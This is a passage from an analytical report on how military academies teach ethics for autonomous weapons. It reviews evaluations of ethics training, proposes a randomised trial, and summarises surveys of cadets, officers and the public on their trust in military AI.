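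Never-skilling seems the most relevant risk for cadets, since a twenty-year-old has little military judgement to lose. If she always receives a score within seconds of deciding, she may never learn to think through a doubtful case and notice for herself what is missing. As a simple precaution, instructors could hide the score for the first few games and have cadets predict it. They could also include scenarios that the model gets wrong and count how many cadets object.

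Bartelt reports no such count. He works for West Point's public affairs office, and the people he quotes, all of whom built the software or taught with it, speak well of it. He does not say how many PY201 cadets used TEELAWS, whether any found it misleading, or how their decisions compared with those of cadets who only had an ordinary seminar. Graf would like every new Army officer to use the software in the basic course that follows commissioning. That would be a much wider use than a test in one academy's philosophy classes, and the Army would do well to learn these things first.

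### Other courses that already run

West Point also teaches AI outside the philosophy department. Beginning with the Class of 2029, all first-year cadets take AI105, an introduction to computing, cyberspace and AI. West Point's *Advancing Military Leadership in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* lists legal and ethical considerations as part of the school's core AI teaching, alongside programming and problem-solving, but does not specify how much time is spent on them. The teaching is mostly technical literacy, which should make it easier to explain to cadets why a munition might mistake a lorry for a launcher.

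Another programme, Moral Terrain Coaching, takes place during the academy's summer field training. Coaches teach leaders to treat a racing heart or sweating as a possible sign that a situation is ethically fraught, and give them feedback after the mission. The method suits a patrol that meets a frightened shepherd. It may help less with autonomous weapons, because an officer who draws a square on a screen and presses "launch" could feel calm and would have to look for warning signs in the facts of the plan instead.

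The US Naval War College in Rhode Island teaches mid-career officers and offers a graduate certificate in Ethics and Emerging Military Technology. Some of its students' papers are public. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Coffin (2019), a Navy lawyer, asked whether targeting can occur without ethical decision-making. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had concluded that autonomous weapons can be lawful if a human authorises their use and engineers design and test them properly. In *Ethics – the Key to Operationalizing AI-Enabled Autonomous Weapons*, Ross Coffey (2021), an Army lieutenant colonel, complained that the commission's 747-page report did not explain what authorisation or proper testing involves. He proposed ethics education tailored to seven kinds of AI worker, from experts and designers to end users and to tactical and strategic leaders without technical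 training.

That is sensibly broader than the American directive, whose training duties mainly concern operators and commanders. The papers are also some of the better evidence that the certificate has an effect, because readers can judge the students' reasoning. But officers who volunteer for an extra ethics certificate were probably already interested in the subject. The college has also helped with younger students. In July 2021, the West Point Association of Graduates' *Cadets Explore Ethics of Emerging Technologies* (2021) described a two-week programme for four cadets, who spent half of it with Naval War College faculty.

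The Naval Academy, which trains future Navy and Marine Corps officers, has more public research and commentary on this subject than public information about courses. *AI Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War* (2023), a study by the academy's Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership and the auditing firm BABL AI, examines the risks that AI weapons create while a country is still preparing for war. It defines these weapons broadly enough to include software that only advises on tactics, which the American directive may not cover. The academy has also published a discussion of the responsibility gap, "Does Terminator Have Rights?", on its ethics blog. Neither the study nor the blog describes what midshipmen are typically taught in class.

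### Playing cards in Britain

The King's Centre for Military Ethics in Britain runs one of the most widely distributed programmes. It belongs to King's College London, whose Defence Studies Department works at the UK Defence Academy in Shrivenham. The centre's best-known product is a pack of playing cards, each with a question about military ethics. According to the centre's *Playing Cards*, researchers drew up the 54 questions from existing ethics courses, tried them out on military focus groups and consulted specialist lawyers. Soldiers can discuss a card informally while they wait for something else, and a web link on each card leads to further material. The cards take very little time and suit people who would never sign up for a seminar.

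The King's Centre for Military Ethics has made a separate set of cards about AI with Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory. *What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems?* considers how much trust is enough, drawing on two philosophers, Heather Roff and David Danks. They distinguish trust based on a system's predictable behaviour from the trust one has in a person whose values one understands. Predictability may be enough for a simple tool in stable surroundings. A weapon that adapts to what it encounters is harder to predict, so Roff and Danks think its operators need something like the second kind of trust, which ordinary military training and purchasing do little to build. They recommend more transparent design, continued testing, and training in how the system reaches its decisions.

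The card would have been useful to the captain, whose munition had presumably behaved well on the range, but a disclaimer restricts the AI cards to teams that develop AI for the defence ministry. The general pack is for everyone else. Since November 2024, British defence policy has required people who work with AI systems to be suitably qualified and experienced, but an infantry officer would have to learn the basics of autonomous weapons elsewhere.

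King's College London describes its results largely in terms of reach. *Saving lives thorough military ethics education* reports that the university's materials have reached soldiers in 162 countries. *Healthcare Ethics during Conflict/Crisis* reports that over 3,000 people in 159 countries have downloaded a related app for medical staff since 2020, an average of about nineteen people per country. The download figure does not show how much they used the app. The number of countries reached cannot support the claim in the first title that lives were saved, because it does not measure whether any soldier acted differently.

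The university also had a reason to present the work favorably, because it submitted a case study with the same title to the national assessment of university research, which influences how much public money each university gets. *Playing at Ethics*, an outside review in The Strategy Bridge, welcomed the pack as a "worthy entry" in the long history of military playing cards. But a reviewer can judge only the cards, and a commander needs to know what happens after a platoon has played with them.

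The same caution applies to the American schools. Readers can normally trust an academy's description of its own course about what exists, who teaches it and what the students do. But they can't learn from it how a typical class differs from the one a reporter visited, which exercises the instructors dropped, or whether graduates make better decisions with a real weapon and an impatient superior officer. Cadets' praise is also weak evidence, because they have little to gain from criticizing the project to the public affairs office.

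### Proposals from the Air Force and Portugal

Most of the ambitious ideas have not yet been put into practice. One appears in *Developing Leaders of Character for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Kuennen, 2023), an article in the *Journal of Character & Leadership Development*, which is published at the US Air Force Academy. The article begins with a workshop in El Paso in November 2022, where cadets, students, philosophers and Air Force personnel discussed a case in which target-identification software had contributed, through a series of mishaps, to avoidable civilian deaths. They spent half an hour on whether the analyst, the developers, the senior leaders who bought the tool or the operator was most to blame before a young officer said, as if it were obvious, that the commander was.

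Kuennen largely agrees, and concludes that the Pentagon should direct more of its AI education to the officers who will command, since at the time it focused on senior leaders, product managers and developers. He draws on a psychological model in which ethical behaviour requires sensitivity, judgement, motivation and character. A rule or a calculation of outcomes can help with judgement, but it cannot make an officer notice that something is wrong or care enough to act on it. On this model, the TEELAWS score would cover only judgement, although the classroom discussion around it might reach the other three.

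Kuennen recommends three methods. In critical dialogue, students discuss open questions at length, which he prefers to the click-through computer courses that servicemembers take. Hands-on practice could start with a hypothetical case and progress to large exercises in which the AI fails and participants have to respond. Moral reminders would repeat the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI at regular intervals, perhaps through a software prompt, much as oaths and service songs repeat older values. Kuennen cites research supporting dialogue and reminders, but it comes from ordinary classrooms and general character education. Reminders look the most likely of the three to lose their effect, because an operator who sees the same sentence before every mission will probably stop reading it within a month.

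The Portuguese proposal is more concerned with tactics. Barroso and Ferreira (2026), in *Emerging Technologies In Military Training*, think the education of Portugal's lieutenants and captains relies too much on lectures and assessment. They would have officers learn the tactical lessons of the war in Ukraine, such as how to work with machines and command scattered units under constant jamming. Instructors would replace many lectures with tactical decision games, simulations and reviews after each exercise. Officers would also read, write and argue about moral and political dilemmas.

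Barroso and Ferreira chose to start with captains because they have enough experience to benefit and will go on to influence companies, staffs and schools. The Army's command could also approve the changes on its own. Captains are a good choice for training on autonomous weapons, since they may decide where and for how long a munition searches for targets. Ideally, the tactical games would include the moral dilemmas, because captains who discuss civilians and rocket launchers in separate classes have not practised the decisions they will face when both are present.

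### A licence for planners

Brennan Deveraux, writing for the US Army War College, would go further and certify people. He thinks the debate about keeping a human in the loop focuses too much on what an operator can do after launch. In *A Human-Centric Framework* (2026), he argues that people always control these weapons because they design them, give them missions and decide where and when to use them. Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" to reject this sort of argument. Deveraux's practical suggestions are stricter than his theory, though, and do not depend on it.

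Deveraux would put one Army school, perhaps the artillery or the aviation school, in charge of autonomous weapons. It would train everyone who plans for or employs them, and those who passed would receive a skill code on their personnel record. This would extend certification beyond operators to the staff officers and commanders who make the larger decisions. Deveraux would consider the requirement for appropriate human judgement met once a certified staff had planned a legal attack. He warns against reserving the decision to launch for very senior officers. His proposal depends on the quality of the course, because the skill code would be little evidence of judgement if officers could earn it by memorising a manual.

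Planners would also have to complete a checklist setting limits for each mission, such as the type of target and the situation in which the weapon may operate. The captain would have had to write down what she knew about the road. Finally, Deveraux wants rules for investigating attacks that go wrong and a database of mishaps like the one the department keeps for aviation safety. The lessons would go to the people who build the weapons, train the users and send them into action. Instructors could then use mistakes made by certified officers in the next year's course.

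## Evaluations of whether ethics training changes soldiers

Evaluating an ethics course requires comparing soldiers who took it with soldiers who did not, and choosing what to measure. The choice matters because an officer may know the rule on proportionality and say in a survey that she would hold fire to spare civilians, but still fire when her own brigade is under attack. Most studies of military ethics training have measured attitudes. A few have used soldiers' reports of their conduct, and hardly any have used direct observation.

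### A Dutch course for ethics teachers

The most recent evaluation comes from the Netherlands, whose armed forces want to teach ethics less through rules and more through character. Pluis, Oomen and colleagues (2026), in *Military Ethics Education For Technology-Immersed Battlefields*, studied the Trainer Course in Military Ethics, which prepares instructors to teach the subject. They asked whether Dutch ethics education achieves this change and keeps up with new technology.

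The Dutch forces now want soldiers to develop a moral compass as well as know the rules, because rules are often too general for the case at hand and people under stress find it harder to reflect. This makes evaluation harder, since an examiner can check in five minutes whether a recruit knows the ban on torture, but no short test shows whether the recruit has become braver or more just.

Pluis and colleagues relied on the experiences of individual participants. They conclude that teachers should use more practical lessons, such as case studies, because ethics is partly a skill. They also want courses to address the tension between obeying rules and building character, and to find ways to keep up with how new technologies affect behaviour. The advice is sensible, but participants' views of a course are weak evidence of what its graduates would do with a drone. Pluis and colleagues call for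 a larger sample and for measurements before and after the training.

*What Sticks?*, an earlier Dutch evaluation by van Baarle, Hartman and colleagues, had the advantage of interviewing participants six to twelve months after a similar course for trainers, when the enthusiasm of the last day had presumably worn off. It too reported outcomes as participants perceived them. A fuller evaluation would also follow the soldiers these trainers teach, since the effects on them ultimately matter more.

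### Film clips in Iraq

The best-known evaluation took place during the Iraq War. In 2006 the US Army's yearly mental health survey in Iraq asked soldiers about ethics for the first time. Fewer than half said they would report a comrade for a violation, and 13% admitted damaging private property unnecessarily. The results were much the same a year later, so the general commanding one division ordered training for everyone under him.

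*Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) describes a session of 60 to 90 minutes built around clips from war films. Soldiers watched a village search from *Platoon*, for example, and discussed how to cope with stress and how much force was excessive. Senior leaders taught the leaders below them, who taught their own subordinates in turn, until the training reached every soldier. Each leader had a script but could also bring up what the unit was facing that week.

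The researchers studied one brigade of about 3,500 soldiers. They used anonymous answers that 397 of its members had given in August 2007, three to four months into a 15-month deployment. The training followed that winter. Three to four months after the training, the researchers randomly selected 500 soldiers, and 421 of them answered the same questions.

| What soldiers reported | Before | After |
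|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed at non-combatants | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| Damaged property when it was not necessary | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant when it was not necessary | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Saw a comrade mistreat a non-combatant | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Met an ethical situation and did not know how to respond | 30.0% | 11.2% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 41.6% | 64.4% |
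| Would allow torture to save a soldier's life | 38.8% | 27.3% |

These are large changes for about an hour of discussion. However, the fall in hitting and kicking could be due to chance, and the share of soldiers who said that members of their unit ignored the rules of engagement changed little, from about 3% to 2.6%. Even after the training, more than a third of soldiers did not agree that they would report a comrade for killing an innocent person.

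### Other explanations for the Iraq results

Self-selection is unlikely to explain the improvement, because the whole brigade had to attend the training and 84% of the soldiers selected for the later survey took part. The brigade's earlier figures were close to the average for soldiers across Iraq, so it was not an unusually bad brigade that was bound to improve.

The passage of time is harder to rule out, since the study had no untrained brigade for comparison. Warner and colleagues point out that soldiers in the 2007 survey who had been in Iraq longer behaved worse, so they would have expected misconduct to rise without the training. This is a good reason to doubt that soldiers simply mellowed, but it is less convincing if the war had changed, and violence in Iraq did fall after the summer of 2007. Combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct in the study, ahead of post-traumatic stress,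 which made no clear difference once the researchers took combat into account.

They considered the two samples comparable in combat experience, but the questions covered the deployment so far, which was about three times as long for the later group. Only slightly more of that group had been attacked or ambushed, 51% compared with 50%. This might mean that the later months were quieter, or that nearly all the soldiers who regularly left the base had come under attack early on, but the figures are not enough to tell which.

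Soldiers may also have given the answers they thought their leaders wanted. They put their surveys in a locked box, which protected them from punishment, but a few months earlier their own sergeants had told them what good conduct looked like, so they still knew the expected answers. This is a serious problem for the question about reporting a comrade, because a favorable answer committed the soldier to nothing. It is a smaller problem for property damage, since a soldier who wanted to look good could have denied it in August too.

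The phrase "when it was not necessary" also makes the figures hard to interpret, because the training may have changed which damage soldiers considered unnecessary. The true improvement was larger than the figures suggest if soldiers learned to see more damage as unnecessary, and smaller if they learned better reasons to call it necessary. To find out, someone would have had to inspect the houses after the searches.

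### Four years at West Point

Andrew Bell, a political scientist who has worked as a researcher for the Red Cross, has studied officers before they go to war. He starts with what he calls the combatant's trilemma, a conflict between achieving the mission, protecting one's own soldiers and protecting civilians. Ratner illustrates it in *How to Train Your Dragoon* with an enemy outpost next to a family's house. An air strike destroys the outpost without risking soldiers but may kill the family. Sending soldiers in on foot spares the family but puts the soldiers at risk. Leaving the outpost alone protects everyone for now but abandons the mission.

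The captain in the valley risked no pilot by launching the munition, but if she had held back, the rocket launcher would have kept firing at her brigade. Autonomous weapons may therefore make attacks less dangerous for the attacker without making restraint any safer.

*Can IHL training influence military conduct in war?* (Bell, 2024) reports surveys of 1,126 trainee officers at the beginning or end of three American programmes. West Point takes four years, the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC) trains students part-time at civilian universities, and Officer Candidate School lasts three months. All three teach the same values and law, but West Point devotes more hours to them.

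Trainees were asked whether they would risk their own unit's safety to limit civilian deaths. At the start, trainees in all three programmes were ambivalent or put their own soldiers first. By the end, West Point cadets favoured the civilians, while trainees in the shorter programmes had changed little or not at all. West Point cadets also turned against intentionally killing a civilian to save a soldier, which most first-year cadets had accepted, according to Ratner. ROTC cadets did not, but both groups became less willing to kill civilians to accomplish a mission.

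Short training may be enough when restraint requires little sacrifice from soldiers. An infantryman in Iraq who stopped breaking furniture gave up almost nothing, and a ROTC cadet who puts a civilian's life above a mission is not yet choosing that civilian over his friends. Accepting danger to one's own unit is a much greater sacrifice, and in Bell's surveys only the four-year programme clearly changed views on whether to accept it. If this is right, a single lesson with TEELAWS could improve how cadets check a target but still leave them unwilling to hold fire when their own side is in danger.

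Bell's comparisons are fairly careful. Civilian students' views stayed the same over their time at university, so growing up alone does not explain the change at West Point. First-year cadets at West Point and in ROTC held similar views, which makes it less likely that West Point merely attracts people who care more about civilians. But Bell compared new cadets with different people who were about to graduate. Some of each class leave before the final year, and if those who leave care less about civilians, the class's average concern for civilians will rise even if nobody changes their mind.

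It is also unclear which part of the four years causes the shift. In his summary, Bell refers to training in the law of war, but he uses that term for a package that includes ethics and military law. In an earlier journal article, he attributed the shift to socialisation, the whole process by which cadets absorb the Army's norms, and found little sign that extra law classes explained it. Cadets live together, hear from combat veterans and notice what sort of officer gets promoted. Bell recommends longer and more intense training, which may well help, but his surveys cannot show that adding twenty hours of law to a three-month course would produce West Point's results.

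### From the classroom to the unit

Bell then asked Army veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan about the officers who had led them. The veterans reported that West Point graduates enforced the law of war more than other officers did. These graduates also seemed to stress values and the protection of civilians more, but these two differences were not statistically significant. Units whose leaders said that protecting civilians was the right thing to do gave civilians much higher priority. That link held after Bell controlled for discipline, morale, enemy threat and time under fire.

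Veterans' accounts are closer to evidence of conduct than cadets' opinions are, but less direct than observing a patrol. The same veteran described both the leader and the unit, so a man who was proud of his platoon might remember both as better than they were. West Point graduates scored no higher on enforcing ordinary rules, as they probably would have if veterans had just liked them more. This counts against biased memory as the explanation for the difference between officers. No similar result tests whether it explains the link between a leader's words and the unit's conduct. A decent platoon may also make it easier for its lieutenant to talk about decency.

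The Red Cross published these findings and also trains soldiers and fighters in the law of war, so it has an interest in finding that such training works. But the summary of its *Military Training in International Humanitarian Law* also highlights the opposing pressures to gain military advantage and protect one's own troops.

### Politics and loyalty

Bell, Gift and Monten (2022), in *The moral foundations of restraint*, surveyed future officers in 12 ROTC battalions. Democratic-leaning cadets were more supportive of protecting civilians than Republican-leaning ones, and part of the gap remained after training. An evaluation that compares two classes should therefore check their political leanings, because a difference that seems to result from good teaching might have existed before the course began.

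Training can also strengthen a value that competes with the one it is meant to teach. The United States teaches foreign soldiers to respect human rights and to obey civilian authorities. In *Soldiers' Dilemma*, Joyce (2022) ran a survey experiment with Liberia's army to see what soldiers do when those norms conflict. The soldiers put loyalty to their unit, the military and shared goals first, and those with the most American training did so most strongly. The experiment did not assign the training, so commanders may have sent their most loyal soldiers. But it is also plausible that months of shared training teach loyalty more effectively than lessons teach respect for human rights.

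A small American study had a similar result. Researchers questioned 55 newly enlisted Marines three times over six weeks of a martial arts programme that includes ethics discussions. The Marines became more likely to say they would act unethically and more tolerant of comrades who did. The study had no comparison group, and the Marines were going through the rest of their early training at the same time, so it cannot show that the programme caused the change. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a course that includes ethics can only help.

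### Tests of skill and of conduct

In a study published in 2011, Swiss researchers tested officers' reasoning instead of their opinions. The 46 officers spent five days working through dilemmas from real Swiss missions. Each officer first wrote a solution alone, then debated it in a small group that had to agree on an answer. Raters working independently judged analyses the officers wrote before and after the course. The officers improved clearly, and the 20 who took another test six months later still did better than at the start, although some of the gain had faded. The 86 people in the comparison group came from other courses and were a few years older, and the researchers did not assign anyone at random. The tests also measured only written analysis, done in a quiet room with time to write.

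In a Norwegian experiment published in 2001, researchers observed conduct directly. They kept 44 cadets awake for most of a week and then told them to attack a camp with live ammunition. Staff had secretly disabled the weapons. The cadets expected dummies, but the figures in the camp were people, who began moving before the order to fire. Twenty-six cadets tried to shoot. Sixteen of the others had noticed that the figures were alive, but only one of those 16 tried to warn the other cadets.

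The experiment shows that researchers can measure conduct without a war, and it suggests measuring whether a person who spots a mistake speaks up. For example, a sergeant on a captain's staff may know about the valley road but assume that someone else has mentioned it. The experiment did not test a course, so it cannot show what teaching would have changed.

| Study | Knowledge or skill | Attitudes | Reported conduct | Observed conduct |
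|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluis and colleagues | Participants' own accounts | Participants' own accounts | No | No |
| Warner and colleagues | Soldiers' sense of being prepared | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bell, trainees | No | Yes | No | No |
| Bell, veterans | No | No | Veterans' accounts of leaders and units | No |
| Swiss officers | Yes, on written dilemmas | No | No | No |

None of these studies measured decisions about autonomous weapons. The Dutch study comes closest, but it examined whether the syllabus keeps up with technology. No randomised trial of military ethics training appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. Officers who want to know whether a lesson will improve their decisions about launching these weapons have to extrapolate from results based on house searches, questionnaires and film clips.

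### A trial that an academy could run

A direct test would be fairly cheap. Suppose 40 classes of 18 cadets take an ethics course in the same year, and each instructor teaches two of them. A coin toss decides which of an instructor's classes gets a lesson with scoring software like TEELAWS and which gets an ordinary seminar, so a gifted teacher helps both groups equally. The two lessons should take the same time and cover the same law and facts about the weapon. If the seminar includes a paper table of who does which task, any difference in results should come from the software's scoring and coaching.

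Six weeks later, all 720 cadets would work through twelve unfamiliar scenarios on a plain screen unlike the software. In each, a program would recommend attacking or holding back, and the cadet could accept, refuse or ask for more information. The program would be wrong in four of the twelve. It might mistake a covered lorry for a launcher, rely on pictures taken before a market opened, or advise against a lawful attack that would save a platoon. Lawyers and engineers would decide the correct answers beforehand, and the researchers would drop any scenario on which these experts disagreed.

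Counting only the mistakes cadets catch would be misleading, because a cadet who refuses every recommendation catches them all. Suppose one class refuses 70% of the machine's wrong recommendations but also 60% of its right ones, a difference of 10 points. Another refuses 60% of the wrong ones and 15% of the right ones, a difference of 45 points. The second class caught fewer errors but is much better at telling good advice from bad. The first has mostly learned to be suspicious, and refusing a correct recommendation could get people killed.

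The number of classes matters as much as the number of cadets. Cadets in one class share a teacher and hear the same arguments, so their answers resemble each other and each cadet adds less new information. Statisticians correct for this with the formula

effective sample = number of cadets / (1 + (class size − 1) × similarity within classes)

If the similarity is 0.05, a plausible value for classrooms, the divisor is 1 + 17 × 0.05 = 1.85. The 720 cadets then provide as much information as about 389 independent cadets, or 195 for each lesson. This gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 64% in the share of cadets who catch a particular error. With only three classes on each side, the trial would probably miss any improvement smaller than about 33 percentage points, so finding no improvement would be very weak evidence that the lesson had failed.

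Cadets will try to please, so the test should record what they do as well as what they say. The screen can log whether a cadet asks for newer pictures or shortens the flight from thirty minutes to ten. The scenarios would work even better in a tactics class, where cadets don't expect an ethics test, provided they agreed earlier in the year to take part in research. Whoever marks the written reasons should not know which lesson each cadet had.

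Measuring attitudes requires another method. *Huntington, Janowitz, or None of the Above?* (2020), a survey of 1,470 West Point cadets, used a list experiment to estimate their real views on controversial questions. In this method, half the cadets see, say, four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I would launch if my commander was in a hurry, even with old pictures". If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.4, about 30% of cadets accept the sensitive statement, and no individual has to admit it. The estimates are rough, so the method works only with large groups.

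The researchers could repeat the test with fewer cadets during the next summer's field training, when the cadets are tired, and have an instructor play an impatient major. In some runs the radio link would fail after launch. In others, one cadet on the staff would receive a report of traffic on the road, and observers would note whether that cadet told the others. People who neither built the software nor teach the course should run the trial and publish their plan before it starts. They should also report how many cadets in each class declined to take part, because the sample will again be self-selected if only keen cadets agree.

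## Surveys of cadets, officers and the public

None of the training studies measured what soldiers think of autonomous weapons. Since 2019, however, other researchers have surveyed cadets in Australia and the United States and serving officers in the United States, Britain and Finland. In January 2026 a polling company put similar questions to the public in nine countries. In most of these surveys, respondents were more uneasy the more machines took over decisions about killing. The main exception was among American officers, who supported some such machines more than they trusted them.

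### How a survey experiment works

In a survey experiment, researchers write several versions of a scenario and randomly assign each participant one to read, whereas an ordinary poll asks everyone the same question. Suppose 100 officers read about a drone whose operator approves each attack, and another 100 read about the same drone attacking by itself. If trust averages 3.4 out of 5 in the first group and 2.9 in the second, removing the operator lowered trust by about half a point, since the groups otherwise differ only by chance.

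A conjoint experiment varies many features at once. An officer might rate a precise, fully autonomous weapon that kills two civilians, then an imprecise one under human control that kills two hundred. Researchers combine the features at random, so they can average the ratings across combinations to estimate how much each feature affects them.

### Officers at the American war colleges

*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Paul Lushenko, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023) reports an experiment of the simpler kind. Lushenko ran it in October 2023 among officers at the US Army War College, where he teaches, and the US Naval War College. Most were majors, lieutenant colonels, colonels or their naval equivalents, and many had been to war. He surveyed the officers he could reach (a convenience sample), so the results do not represent the whole force.

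Four groups read about AI technologies that differed in the level of decision and the type of oversight. A fifth group read a baseline version that left both out. Lushenko gives each combination a name:

- **Centaur warfare:** AI helps with tactical decisions on the battlefield, and humans oversee it.
- **Minotaur warfare:** AI makes tactical decisions under machine oversight.
- **Mosaic warfare:** AI helps with strategic decisions about the war as a whole, and humans oversee it.
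- **Singleton warfare:** AI makes strategic decisions under machine oversight.

The officers rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from 1 to 5. Trust here means believing that a machine will reliably perform as expected. Compared with the baseline group, trust was 18.8% lower for singleton warfare and 10.5% lower for mosaic warfare. If the baseline average were 3.0, trust that was 18.8% lower would average about 2.4. Support for singleton warfare was 18.3% lower than in the baseline group.

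Support for minotaur warfare was about 6.5% higher than in the baseline group, the highest of the four, and significantly higher than the officers' trust in it. Lushenko calls this a "trust paradox". He suggests that officers may feel obliged to embrace minotaur warfare, despite their doubts, because the Army and Navy are planning for it.

That is plausible, but the ratings cannot confirm it. It would not be paradoxical for an officer to want the Army to buy a drone she does not yet trust so that engineers can test it before an enemy fields a better one. The category is also broad. Lushenko describes machine oversight as weapons that choose their own targets, but also describes minotaur warfare as machines controlling humans in combat. Someone could support using a gun that shoots down drones by itself and still refuse to take orders from a computer.

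### What makes officers trust a weapon

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment from the same month and the same two colleges. Officers imagined a large war in which the US Army uses a new AI technology against an equally strong enemy. Each officer rated nine versions of the technology, which varied at random on nine features. This time they rated only their trust in it. The table converts the main estimates to points on the five-point scale.

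| Change in the scenario | Change in average trust |
|---|---|
| Most civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −1.2 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared by human and machine | −0.4 |
| Maximum instead of moderate precision | +0.4 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.4 |
| High instead of medium contribution to the mission | +0.2 |

Civilian deaths affected the officers' trust about three times as much as autonomy did. But this comparison depends on the values Lushenko chose. His scenarios ranged from at most two deaths to 200 or more, and a narrower range would presumably have had a smaller effect. Full autonomy reduced trust further when the technology was meant to strike targets. But the officers also trusted shared control more than manually operated systems, so they did not simply want as much human control as possible. Whether China, Russia or an American ally also had the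 technology made no clear difference.

The officers' comments help to explain the numbers. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," but accepted that it would be a big part of the future. Another would tolerate civilian casualties "if it saves at least as many US soldiers". The proportionality rule sets no rate of one civilian per soldier, though many people would find that exchange fair. An instructor could use this answer to teach the rule.

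According to Lushenko, a 2025 study by Miron and colleagues found that senior British officers weigh largely the same factors.

### Australian cadets in 2019

Galliott and Wyatt (2020), in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, report an early 2019 survey of more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, nearly all aged 18 to 24. The researchers described four levels of robot independence and asked how willing the trainees would be to deploy on a combat mission in a team with such robots.

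| What the robot does | Unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with it |
|---|---|
| Needs an operator to control every function | 3.3% |
| Performs some preprogrammed functions by itself | 6.0% |
| Makes preprogrammed decisions to use force in set areas | About 32% |
| Fits common definitions of a lethal autonomous weapon | About 47% |

The third robot most resembles the captain's loitering munition, which could attack on its own inside a square she had drawn. Galliott and Wyatt compare the robot to a semi-autonomous weapon, but if no person selects its targets, it is autonomous under the American definition. Of those surveyed, 51.7% would deploy with it, and about one in six were unsure.

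About 47% of the cadets would be unwilling to deploy with the fourth robot, although Galliott and Wyatt write that a majority would be. Their own breakdown puts the unwilling at 48.2% of Army cadets, 50% of Air Force cadets and 41.9% of Navy midshipmen, which cannot combine to more than half. The 47% total weights these figures by the size of each service. Only 13.2% of the cadets were fully willing.

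Their reasons were mostly practical. Over 86% rated targeting accuracy as an important risk, and 83% rated safety as one. Loss of human control was important to 75.5%, but accountability to only 59.4%. The last figure is surprisingly low, because these cadets will have to answer for an attack. Galliott and Wyatt suspect that the cadets worried more about a machine going rogue than about military accountability, which officers already have to consider.

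When the researchers asked about possible benefits, between 83% and 89% of cadets rated reducing harm to Australian forces, allies and civilians as important. Fewer than 12% said the same about enemy combatants. Galliott and Wyatt call this a warning sign and recommend more ethics training. Soldiers may lawfully attack enemy fighters, so the result may be less worrying than it looks. But the law protects fighters who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, and a cadet who gives no thought to harming the enemy may not ask whether a weapon can recognise these protected fighters.

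A later chapter by Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka (2025) in *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems* also analyses a survey of the academy's cadets. This appears to be the same survey, so the chapter probably adds new analysis but no newer responses. Those cadets answered before ChatGPT was released and the full-scale war in Ukraine began, so today's cadets might well answer differently.

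### American cadets and the digital natives

Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, the philosopher who set out the responsibility gap, surveyed US military cadets in a 2024 study. They discuss it with Henschke in the Army War College podcast episode *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*. Lushenko says that senior officers have learned to support capabilities they do not trust, and that cadets can be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare about as much as they now trust AI for strategic decisions.

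A survey of attitudes cannot support the word "trained". It might show that cadets are open to persuasion, but only a comparison of cadets with and without the training could show that it works. Whether an academy should train cadets to trust autonomous weapons is a separate question, which depends on how good the weapons are.

Sparrow says on the podcast that familiarity with a technology can bring wisdom but can also stop people noticing what is wrong with it. He is replying to a common argument that young officers grew up with digital technology, so their elders should defer to them. Cadets' ease with a targeting screen is therefore poor evidence that they understand it. The West Point cadets who distrusted their own balloon-bursting tanks had some basis for their distrust, because they had watched the tanks make mistakes.

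### Finnish officers in 2023 and 2025

The Finnish survey is more recent and comes from a country that borders Russia. *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* (Turunen and Keinonen, 2026) reports answers from 134 students on the Finnish general staff officer course in 2023 and 2025. That was 69% of those invited, a good response rate for busy officers.

One survey question was whether an advanced AI could manage a limited operation and give orders to soldiers. Many officers replied that a human must stay responsible for decisions about lethal force. Some thought a machine could issue an order when there was practically no alternative, and others would let AI give orders to autonomous systems but not to people. Many would rely on an AI's picture of the battlefield only if the AI had a proven record and they could understand how it worked.

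Opinion shifted between the two years. By autumn 2025, in most answers, students opposed limiting AI to routine data collection and favoured using it as widely as possible, often arguing that an adversary would not hold back. Different students answered each year, so individual officers may not have changed their minds. But the war in Ukraine had gone on for another two years, and drones had become more important in it.

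Turunen and Keinonen summarise the officers' main condition as a human *on* the loop, but many of the answers they describe give a human the last word, which is closer to a human *in* the loop. The difference matters greatly when an officer has only three seconds to stop a gun. Turunen and Keinonen also conclude that "a small nation cannot afford moral superiority", which is their own moral judgement rather than a survey result. Finnish officers could reasonably object that small nations are also bound by the law of armed conflict.

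### The public in nine countries

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people carried out by the polling company Ipsos in January 2026, with 1,000 respondents each in the United States, Britain, China, Taiwan, Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, three lethal and three non-lethal, which varied in their degree of automation. One of the mildest was analysing satellite images to find supply routes, and the most extreme was a defence system that detected and destroyed enemy units without human intervention.

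People preferred non-lethal uses to lethal ones, and their support fell as automation increased. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in all nine countries, but the public was fairly permissive about other uses. The best predictor of support was whether people thought AI benefits society, followed by how hawkish they were. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions mainly reduced support for the fully autonomous weapon and did not turn people against military AI as a whole.

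Every respondent rated the same six uses, so this was not a survey experiment in Lushenko's sense. The uses also differed in more than lethality and automation. For example, recommending safe evacuation routes sounds humane for reasons that have little to do with how much the machine decides. The low rating for autonomous killing is more convincing because it appeared everywhere, even though the question called the weapon a defence system.

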